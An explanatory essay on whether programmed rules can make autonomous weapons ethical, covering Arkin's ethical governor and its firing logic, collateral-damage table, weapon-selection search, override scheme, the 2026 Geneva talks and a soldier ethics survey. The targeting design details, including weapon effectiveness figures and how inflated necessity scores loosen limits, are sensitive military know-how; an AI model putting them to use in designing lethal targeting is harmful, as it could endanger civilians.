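# Can programmed ethical rules make a war-fighting robot ethical?

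## What is being claimed when a weapon is called ethical?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Over the past two decades, some engineers have proposed programming such weapons with rules taken from the laws of war, so that they hold fire when a law-abiding soldier would. People sometimes call the resulting weapon or robot "ethical". The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, govern how armies fight and bind all sides alike, but they do not determine whether a war is justified.

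Suppose a state invades its neighbour to annex a province. The invader sends an autonomous aircraft over a town that the neighbour's army is defending. The aircraft detects an anti-aircraft gun parked against a hospital wall. Its software estimates that a missile would kill dozens of patients, so it does not fire. It later detects the defenders' artillery in an open field, with no civilians nearby, and destroys the guns and their crews. Only those guns were holding up the invading column, and the town falls by evening. The aircraft has broken no rule about targets, but it has helped to conquer a town that the invader had no right to take.

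Someone who calls this aircraft ethical could mean that its behaviour complies with the rules of conduct. This is the conduct claim, and it is at least largely empirical. Testers can fly the aircraft over mock towns, investigators can review its strikes, and both can compare the results with what human pilots do.

Someone who calls the aircraft ethical might be making the stronger claim that it is a moral agent, something that makes moral judgements and acts on them. Strike records would not settle this agency claim, because a machine could avoid attacking the hospital every time without understanding why patients matter. Anyone defending the claim needs an account of what moral agency requires, and then evidence about what goes on inside the machine.

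Or the speaker might mean that the aircraft's task is justified. The evidence for this task claim lies almost entirely outside the aircraft, in facts about who attacked whom, why, and what else they could have done. Suppose the manufacturer sold the same model to the defenders. Two aircraft with the same code and the same spotless record would then fly over the town, one to capture it and the other to defend it. Every test of conduct or agency must give the same result for both. If only one task is justified, as most people would think, then no test of the machine alone could reveal the difference.

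The claims can also be true or false in other combinations. A conscript who defends his country and shoots prisoners is a moral agent on the right side who behaves atrociously. A minefield that the same country lays along its border may serve a just defence, but it is not an agent, and it will kill farmers and soldiers indiscriminately.

Engineers who propose these weapons mostly make the conduct claim. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, follow the roboticist Ronald Arkin in aiming for a machine that does better than people on the battlefield, above all at avoiding war crimes. They set aside whether anyone could build a robot that acts rightly in every case. In their view, engineers need not first create a "truly 'ethical' robot". It would seem to be enough for a robot to comply with the laws of war and its military's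 orders, or to act ethically in the particular situations for which its makers intend it, though they warn that even compliance may be harder to program than it sounds.

That is a sensible engineering goal, but it is much narrower than the word "ethical" suggests. It is also comparative, so a robot that commits one unlawful killing where soldiers would have committed five meets the standard. Lin and colleagues think human misconduct is common enough to make the standard look low. They add that battlefield abuses discredit a campaign even if the reasons for entering it were just. The invader's aircraft is the reverse case, in which the fighting is clean but the reason for it is bad.

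### What makes a weapon autonomous

In moral philosophy, an autonomous being is roughly one that governs itself by its own reasons. The military use of the word requires much less. Lin and colleagues call a machine autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. They explicitly set aside free will, personhood and moral responsibility. So calling a weapon "autonomous" does not support the agency claim.

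Campaigners for a treaty likewise define these weapons by function. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. In an explainer, the Turkish news outlet Anews points out that the person who switches one on may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

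This definition doesn't depend on a weapon's shape or sophistication. Even the most advanced drone falls outside it if a remote operator picks every target, while a naval mine that detonates when a passing ship matches a stored magnetic pattern arguably falls inside, though it uses no artificial intelligence. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a given strike fits the definition, because public information often does not show how far a person was involved. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, cites activists who say that militaries have already used drones that can strike on their own in some conflicts, and adds that such use is not yet widespread.

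### The rules of conduct

Understanding the conduct claim requires knowing the rules. *Distinction* is the rule that armies may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An army may attack a tank, for example, but not a bus full of commuters. Appearance is not always enough to identify a lawful target, because a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight stops being one while still wearing the same uniform. Hospitals have special protection, which they can lose if a side uses them for acts harmful to its enemy, but even then the attacker must normally give a warning first.

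*Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Levelling a block of flats to destroy one parked truck would violate it. If the basement housed the headquarters of an entire offensive, lawyers could disagree, because the law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. An attack is judged by what was expected at the time, so a strike that kills civilians nobody could have known about may be lawful, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it hurts nobody. Proportionality also explains why the invader's aircraft held its fire. The anti-aircraft gun was a military objective, so distinction alone would have allowed an attack, but the expected harm to the patients on the other side of the wall ruled it out.

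Attackers must also take *precautions*, which means doing what is feasible to spare civilians. An air force that plans to bomb a munitions factory should check that the factory still makes munitions. If the workers go home in the evening, it should strike at night, provided the attack can wait until then without much military disadvantage.

*Military necessity* concerns how far an attack is needed for a legitimate military aim. Troops who can drive past an empty farmhouse have no need to burn it down. Necessity is a further limit on force, and a commander cannot cite it as an excuse for breaking the other rules. An aim can be legitimate in this sense even in a war of conquest, because the law counts destroying the enemy's artillery as a military advantage whichever side is the invader.

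*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and against whom its forces may or must use force in a mission. A patrol's orders might forbid it to shoot unless someone shoots first, even where the laws of war would let it attack enemy soldiers on sight. Such orders can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids.

The laws of war and the rules of engagement deserve different weight in judging whether a weapon is ethical. Lin and colleagues treat a breach of either as unlawful behaviour, which is reasonable enough for a study of discipline. But the invader's own commanders wrote the rules of engagement, while the laws of war were not written by its army to suit this campaign. By following those rules of engagement perfectly, a machine shows only that it carries out the invader's orders.

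### Going to war and fighting it

Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how war can be right, has two parts. The justice of the war, *jus ad bellum*, concerns whether resorting to war is justified. The usual tests include whether there is a just cause (the standard example is defence against an attack), whether peaceful means have run out, and whether the harm of the whole war is out of scale with what is at stake. This last test and one of the rules of conduct are both called proportionality, which causes some confusion because the test covers an entire war and the rule covers a single attack. Conduct in war, *jus in bello*, concerns whether the fighting respects limits on targets and harm, and includes all the rules in the previous section.

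The law deliberately separates the justice of a war from the conduct of those fighting it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains much of the modern law on attacks. Its preamble rules out any difference in protection based on the causes for which the parties fight. This rule is practical, because nearly every government at war believes, or at least claims, that it is in the right. If a prisoner's safety depended on the justice of his side's cause, each army would decide the question in its own favour and prisoners on both sides would lose their protection.

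Many people find it strange that, under this separation, defenders can break the laws of war by shelling a crowded market while the invader's aircraft complies with them. The invasion is still illegal, but the state that launched it, and perhaps its leaders, must answer for that under a different body of law. Theorists disagree about whether morality divides in the same way. Traditional theorists hold that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they obey the rules of conduct, while revisionists deny that this permission extends to a side with no just cause.

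Under this division, the claim about the aircraft's conduct and the claim about its task are judged by separate standards. Rules about targets do not cover why the war began, so a weapon could apply them without error and fly the same mission for either the invader or the defender.

### Machines that behave well and machines that judge

The agency claim also needs to be broken down, since a machine can be involved in ethics to different degrees without being a full moral agent. James Moor, an American philosopher of computing, gave the usual classification in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). His first class, machines whose use has ethical consequences, is broad enough to include any bomb. The classes that matter for autonomous weapons are narrower.

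Moor calls a machine an *implicit ethical agent* if its design makes it behave acceptably without representing any ethical ideas. Moor's examples include cash machines, which pay out the right sum, and autopilots, which keep passengers safe. A weapon could also be an implicit ethical agent. If its makers restrict its seeker to military radar emissions, it will not home in on a school, even though it has no concept of a school or a child.

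An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical categories and reasons with them, somewhat as a chess program represents positions and works out moves. It might store the categories "civilian" and "forbidden", combine them with sensor data and derive a verdict on a proposed strike. Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any action that breaks one. It seems to be an explicit ethical agent, though how much reasoning such checking involves is debatable.

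A *full ethical agent* can make moral judgements across a wide range of situations and justify them. The standard example is an ordinary adult human, and people usually assume that a full ethical agent needs consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be one.

The middle kind is easily mistaken for the last because both names contain the word "ethical". In "explicit ethical agent", the word describes the subject matter of the calculation. Tax software calculates with legal concepts, often more reliably than its buyers do, and nobody infers that it has a duty to pay tax. Similarly, a weapon that computes with the concept of a forbidden target may be no closer to having duties of its own. Evidence that the computation works well supports the conduct claim.

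Even if a weapon were a full ethical agent, the highest kind, that would not establish the task claim. Full ethical agents have joined unjust wars throughout history, some after careful thought. An explicit agent whose stored categories cover only targets and harm does not compute whether the invasion is just.

### The law and the Geneva conference of 2026

Existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks about creating one take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

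The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussions. It gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which is undecided but could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the route to a binding text was "still open", according to Anews.

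A majority had wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, puts the number of countries that backed binding rules on a short timetable at about 100. Stop Killer Robots gave a similar figure midway through the conference week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

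The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. This was expected, since *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had described American and Russian resistance at the experts' meeting in September. The Los Angeles Times says leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to act. That is a plausible explanation, but the article quotes neither government saying so. There is also an argument of principle that existing humanitarian law is adequate and new obligations are unnecessary. Anews lists this among the questions that divide governments.

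*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, reportedly because Russia objected to both. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so his account of who objected to what deserves some caution. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" fits the other reports.

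The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of humanitarian law, also wanted a treaty and regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one (ICRC, 2026). It asks states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council in a statement headlined with the demand that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

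Both sides in Geneva were arguing about conduct and human control. The drafts that Løvold describes would have clarified or codified existing humanitarian law and added new rules where necessary, but humanitarian law applies in the same way whoever started the war. If states adopted everything the Red Cross asks for, the invader might have to limit its aircraft to attacking guns and vehicles, make its effects more predictable and keep an operator in a position to stop it. The aircraft could then go back to clearing the road for the invading column without breaking the new treaty. The Charter of the United Nations prohibits invading a neighbour, and that prohibition applies to states.

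## How does a programmed ethical governor decide whether to fire?

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the ethical governor and tested it on a simulated drone. The US Army Research Office funded the wider project with $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Arkin told the magazine that the proposal had been a hard sell and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the result. The prototype is still a good example of how such rules work inside a machine. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. The group also published its algorithm and test cases in enough detail for outsiders to follow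 each step.

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions, called the behavioural controller, and the hardware that steers the drone and releases its weapons. When the controller selects an attack, the governor allows, changes or blocks it.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the requirement formally. Let U be the set of possible lethal responses that break a rule. The governor must ensure that every proposed response ρ is not in U (ρ ∉ U). If ρ is in U, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ∅, which here means no attack. It then notifies the planning software and the operator. The formula is simple because the people who write the rules must do the hard part,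 which is deciding what belongs in U.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that the governor is a bottleneck that could slow a weapon down and block legitimate attacks, and that it cannot generate lawful attacks of its own. Most critics of such weapons have the opposite worry, that they will kill too readily. Arkin's team would accept much of the paper's description. They put the bottleneck there deliberately, to force a second check before the machine kills anyone.

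### Rules and evidence

The prototype stores each rule as a record. Its fields show whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and whether it is active on this mission. The record also contains an English description for human readers and a logical formula for the program. Only the formula affects whether the weapon fires, so it needs to capture the description accurately.

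The cultural property rule, as described, forbids attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, among others. The rule's formula is TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark, where "discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the governor blocks the attack. The coders have therefore made the rule stricter than its description, because the formula also protects soldiers who stand near a museum, even from a weapon too small to damage the building. Similarly, the description of the hospital rule omits the circumstances in which a hospital loses its protection. Rules that are too strict make the army forgo some targets, which is perhaps the right way to err, but a coder could just as easily write a formula that is too loose.

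The program's long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which stay the same from one mission to the next. Its short-term memory holds the current mission's rules of engagement. Some of these are further prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking outside the mission's boundaries, and others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The laws of war never oblige the robot to attack, so its only reasons to kill come from the rules of engagement.

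To apply these rules, the governor needs facts about the target. One module combines sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into short statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the orders allow attacks) or close to a medical facility. It stores them in a shared memory called the blackboard and recomputes them every time the controller proposes a response.

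Under the design, the perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ that λ must reach before the drone is allowed to attack. If τ is 0.95 and the software classes a group of people as combatants with a certainty of 0.9, the drone is not allowed to attack them, though it could circle for a better view.

### The order of the checks

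The governor's algorithm runs in this order:

1. It proceeds only while the machine has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks that the identification of the target is certain enough.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies. If a target it had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the block and the mission continues.
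4. It evaluates the active obligations. At least one must apply, or the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition or causing too much collateral harm. If the search fails, there is no attack.
6. The last component before the weapon, which the team calls the lethality permitter, opens the gate.

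In logical notation, the machine fires only if

A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ I ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ S

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A, N and R stand for authorisation, necessity and responsibility, and I for adequate identification. Each f is a prohibition that might apply to the attack, each o is an obligation that might apply, and S means that the search in step 5 succeeded.

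Under the formula, the weapon never fires if nobody enters any obligations, but the third check always passes if nobody enters any prohibitions. Leaving a law off the list of prohibitions therefore removes a restraint on firing.

In the design that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, obligations are the "sole justification" for lethal force. Permission would be enough for most soldiers, but they argue that it is inadequate for the robot. They want the mission's orders to define exactly which attacks are acceptable, which helps to establish who is responsible for them.

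This is a sensible way to keep a machine from attacking everything the law allows. But "obligation" means less here than it does in ordinary moral talk. In the governor, an obligation applies when a target's description matches an entry in the mission file, whereas people who say that a soldier had an obligation to shoot usually imply that there was a good reason to.

### Choosing a weapon

The search in step 5 draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are proportionate. Walzer's principle also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths.

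The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that break a prohibition, and estimates the damage and casualties for the rest. It keeps the release point with the lowest estimate. If that harm is still too high for the target's military necessity, or if no lawful release point exists, the program moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. If no weapons remain, it does not allow the robot to fire.

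The team invented the figures behind these estimates. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, it gave a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb an effectiveness of 90%, a Hellfire missile 20% and a chain gun 2%. The bomb's damage radius is 500 feet for buildings, 1,000 feet for combatants and 2,000 feet for civilians. The missile's radii are 10, 10 and 20 feet, and the chain gun's radius for civilians is one foot.

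The program uses a table to decide how much collateral damage is acceptable. It grades the expected damage as none, low, medium or high. For each score of military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), the table sets the worst grade that the program will accept.

| Military necessity of the target | Worst collateral damage accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
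| 5 | High |

Arkin's team describes these values as purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticize the table as a proposal for real wars. Still, it shows that coding a rule of proportionality requires someone to choose a formula, because the law supplies none. In this version, levels 3 and 4 permit the same amount of harm, and level 5 sets no limit, so only the prohibitions protect people near a target with a score of 5.

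The search also falls somewhat short of double intention. It minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon whose best release point is acceptable. If the bomb passes, the program never evaluates the missile, even if the missile would spare everyone nearby. Minimising harm across all weapons would mean accepting a lower chance of destroying the target, which the algorithm does only when the table requires it.

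### The cemetery and the convoy

The team demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In both published cases, a fixed-wing drone flies along a set path with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It is authorised to attack gatherings of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. No important targets are known to be in the area, so the military necessity is 2. The team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

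In the first case, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes to attack them. The blackboard records that the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The first and last facts match the prohibition on cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack without searching for a weapon and reports which rule was responsible.

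The case is based on a 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. So the correct answer for the test was a decision that people had already made without a governor. The simulation shows that a program can reproduce that decision if someone first writes a suitable rule and classifies the cemetery as a landmark. If the same fighters had buried their comrade in an open field, none of the prohibitions the team listed for these cases would have protected them.

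In the second case, the drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" in the mission file does apply, so the program begins its search with the GBU-12.

The program rejects release points that would put the hospital inside the circle of structural damage, because they violate the laws of war. It also rejects points that would damage the flats, because a target of this necessity justifies only limited harm. It then finds a point that leaves both buildings intact. Every release point endangers civilians, and even the best one may kill people in the taxi. The program counts this as low collateral damage, which the table permits at level 2, so it allows the drone to drop the bomb.

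This outcome depends on several choices that people made beforehand, including how they worded the formulas. The cemetery rule applies when a target is near a landmark, whereas the hospital rule, as the team used it here, applies when a bomb would damage the hospital. The convoy was close to the hospital, so if the coders had written the hospital rule like the cemetery rule, the governor would have blocked the attack at step 3 and nobody in the taxi would have been in danger.

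The necessity score matters just as much. At level 1, the table allows no collateral damage, so the program would have had to reject the bomb and try a Hellfire. The missile has a much smaller chance of destroying the convoy, but it would spare the taxi if the taxi was more than 20 feet from the impact. The team seems unsure how important the convoy is, since it calls the necessity relatively low when it sets up the mission and moderate when it explains why the drone may endanger the taxi.

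### What the simulation assumes

In both cases, the governor starts with correct information about the scene. The team calls accurate target identification a major assumption of its research. Arkin and colleagues later wrote that existing technology could not do this in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply the relevant information in advance. The demonstrations therefore test how the rules work when given an accurate description of the scene, but provide no evidence that a drone could produce one.

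The assumption that the target has been correctly identified leaves out much of what makes distinction hard. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that in asymmetric wars, where fighters may not wear uniforms, even people find it extremely difficult to tell them from civilians. If a governor receives the statement "target is a combatant" about a farmer, it may permit firing on a civilian even though it applies its rules correctly.

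A more recent paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), makes similar assumptions. It describes a simulated autonomous weapon that may attack only if its target classifier has an overall accuracy of at least 88%, a figure assumed for the exercise. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and the classifier is right about 88% of fighters and 88% of civilians. It would correctly label 44 fighters but also label 114 civilians as fighters, so nearly three quarters of the people it marked as targets would be civilians. A real system could require more certainty before each attack, but it would then miss more fighters.

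The project nevertheless met both its goals, according to Arkin's (2009) report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. The goals were to survey opinion on lethal autonomous systems and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller, which the group tested in simulation. Arkin is more cautious in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where he calls the work very preliminary and lists identifying combatants and translating the law into usable code among the daunting problems that remain.

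Researchers have continued to use the basic design since the prototype. Dennis and Fisher describe a later version from Arkin's laboratory that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and prompts a robot to intervene when, for instance, someone raises their voice. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a related mechanism keeps civilian systems within social, legal and ethical rules that people can easily modify. Much the same mechanism can evidently enforce very different rules, which is useful to engineers but also means that the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the rules themselves are ethical.

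Other researchers have tried to improve the mechanism. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces its development from Arkin's governor to "consequence engines", which simulate the results of several possible actions before filtering them, and to recent designs that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules. It argues that governors and consequence engines evaluate only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system has strayed from acceptable behaviour. This might matter in the convoy case, because Arkin's governor applies its table to each proposed attack separately. If ten strikes each endanger one taxi, it counts each strike as low collateral damage.

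### What the program never tests

Even with perfect sensors and better rules, the governor would depend on several inputs whose merits it cannot check. The first is authorisation, which must be set to "true" before the program does anything else. The program does not check whether the commander who supplied that value had good grounds for launching the mission. It handles the assumption of responsibility in the same way.

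The necessity score is more troubling, because it determines how many civilians the machine may put at risk. It reflects how important the target is to the mission. A bridge might score 5 because its destruction would trap an army that is defending its own capital. The program would permit high collateral damage, since the calculation doesn't account for whether the mission is worth accomplishing. Someone who wants to permit more collateral damage can also enter a higher score.

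Arkin and colleagues describe a companion to the governor, called the ethical adaptor, which can restrict the robot's weapons after a strike. It keeps a running total labelled "guilt", though they stress that the label does not imply any feeling. If a strike does significantly more damage than the governor estimated, the adaptor increases the total by a(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of casualties and damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables all of them until people have reviewed what happened, though operators may be able to override this.

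The adaptor is attractive because it makes a machine that has misjudged one attack less dangerous in the next. But the multiplier a falls as the military necessity of the mission rises. If β − θ is 40, a mission with a = 0.75 adds 30 points of guilt, and a more important one with a = 0.25 adds only 10 for the same civilian deaths. (The team used 0.75 for a mission of middling necessity; the other numbers are illustrative.) A commander who rates every mission as vital would therefore weaken the correction after a strike, as well as loosening the limits before it.

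To apply the order to engage convoys, the program checks whether the target is an enemy convoy. It does not check whether destroying the convoy would achieve anything, or whether the soldiers in it are doing something that could justify killing them. The side that programs the mission also defines who counts as an enemy.

The governor never receives the reason for the war as a separate input. People have acted on that reason before they give the authorisation, score the targets and write the orders, and the program receives only the results. When Arkin argues that such machines could outperform soldiers, he says openly that he is mostly concerned with failings in the conduct of war rather than what led people into it. The governor does what he designed it to do, but its approval of an attack does not show whether anyone should have sent the drone.

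### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's group wanted people to answer for the orders given to the program, and did not expect the program to vet them itself. The group designed another component, the responsibility advisor, to make sure these people knew what they were responsible for. It was replying to philosophers who doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. Arkin's group thinks the problem can be solved if the machine's makers and users openly accept responsibility at each stage, including the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

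Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and the system checks them against a database.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The system displays each obligation to use force in plain language, together with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one at a time.
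4. The operator reviews and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since that training.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the rules to the governor. If the drone later destroys a market, investigators will know who accepted which orders. The advisor might also make a careless operator stop and think, but this is an open question because the group had implemented it only partially and its published test was very modest. In that test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the system displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group said it was still running experiments on whether the advice made people more law-abiding.

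The advisor can confirm that an operator has the right training and has ticked every box. The design also calls for it to give the operator an explanation of how the planners established military necessity. But that explanation comes from the operator's own side, and the commander has approved the mission before the operator sees it. An officer who doubts the reason for the war could register that doubt only by declining to sign.

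### Overrides and the two keys

The operator can also override the governor's decision during the mission, so the final permission to fire depends on both the governor's setting and any override.

| Governor's setting | Operator override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | No | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

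Logicians call this function "exclusive or", meaning that the weapon may fire if either the governor's approval or the override is present, but not both. Implementing the table literally would create a hazard. Suppose an operator overrides an approved attack to stop it, and a moment later the governor withdraws its approval because an ambulance has arrived. The override would now reverse a refusal, and the weapon could fire. Separate "stop" and "permit" commands would avoid this, and Arkin's description in Communications of the ACM suggests two controls, one of them like a big red button that stops the weapon from shooting.

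Using an override to force an attack is harder than using one to stop an attack. One person can stop an attack instantly from the console, without reading any explanation first. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, each with a separate coded authorisation. The system first shows the operator every rule that the attack would break, and the operator must acknowledge each one. It also notifies US military lawyers and international authorities of the override.

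Arkin and colleagues allow this second kind of override because Walzer thought that leaders might have to break the laws of war in the face of imminent catastrophe. Once people use it, Arkin and colleagues no longer regard the machine as autonomous but as an extension of the soldiers who gave the command, and they hold those soldiers fully responsible. They generally advise against using the override and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only by holding its fire.

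Changing the laws stored in the robot's long-term memory requires separate two-key permission, and operators must be told of any change made since their training and accept it in writing. This should stop a single angry or corrupt officer from quietly deleting the rule about hospitals. It offers much less protection if the army itself wants the rule gone, because the army holds both keys.

The published design has no comparable lock on short-term memory, presumably because the memory's contents have to change with every mission. Yet short-term memory holds the obligations to attack. The notice to international authorities is the only safeguard here that involves anyone outside the army using the weapon, and only an override triggers it. If the invader's aircraft follows its orders and destroys the defenders' artillery in an open field, nobody has to override anything, so no notice goes out.

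## Would a weapon that follows the laws of war behave better than soldiers?

Arkin expects that a weapon with an ethical governor could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly. He thinks fewer violations would save enough civilians to make the research worth pursuing.

The best of Arkin's six reasons is that a machine need not protect itself. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at night and does not slow down. A soldier who waits to see whether the driver is confused or carrying a bomb may die, so he may fire early and kill a family. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. This advantage doesn't require clever software. But it shrinks if soldiers are next to the robot, and Arkin (2015) wants these machines to work alongside soldiers, not replace them.

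A machine also feels no anger. Arkin lists revenge for dead comrades, frustration and pleasure in killing among the explanations for war crimes, and designers can leave these out. A machine need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment" either, in which people under stress distort or ignore new information that conflicts with what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

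His other reasons are mostly predictions. He expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information from more sources before firing, and to watch the soldiers around them and report abuses, which might deter some of them. The last seems right, but an unarmed robot with a camera and a radio could do the same.

Some of the advantages don't require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may sit on another continent and has no need to fire in self-defence. Arkin worries that such distance numbs people to killing, and he points to documented abuses of drones under direct human control. Don Howard, who defends autonomous weapons in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, disagrees that distance has this effect. He says drone operators often watch a target for hours, see the wife and children, and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress. If he is right, it is harder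 for an autonomous weapon to improve on a remotely piloted drone than on a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) to show that soldiers set a low standard. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006 and also held focus groups (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The study was mainly about mental health, but it was the first in its series to include questions about battlefield ethics (U.S. Army, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*).

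Arkin reports these answers, among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

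Well over a third of both groups also said torture should be allowed, whether to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants.

These figures are alarming, but most of them measure attitudes rather than behaviour. A marine who tells a researcher that he would never report a friend might do so after seeing him shoot a child, and a soldier who says he would report a friend might keep quiet. The 10% figure does concern behaviour, but it covers people who said they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. It is not a rate of unlawful killing, and it includes physical abuse that an armed aircraft could not commit. Howard calls the number of admitted war crimes in the survey staggering, which goes further than this evidence allows.

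The published figures also differ. Arkin's table implies that about 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), which uses the same survey, gives 44%. It also gives a figure of 13% of soldiers for property damage alone. It isn't clear why the numbers differ, but in either case at least a large minority of soldiers would not commit to reporting a killing.

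The research gives stronger support to Arkin's view of what causes misconduct, which is that battle puts ordinary people under pressures they handle badly. In MHAT IV, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants. Warner and colleagues later found that the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment once they took combat into account.

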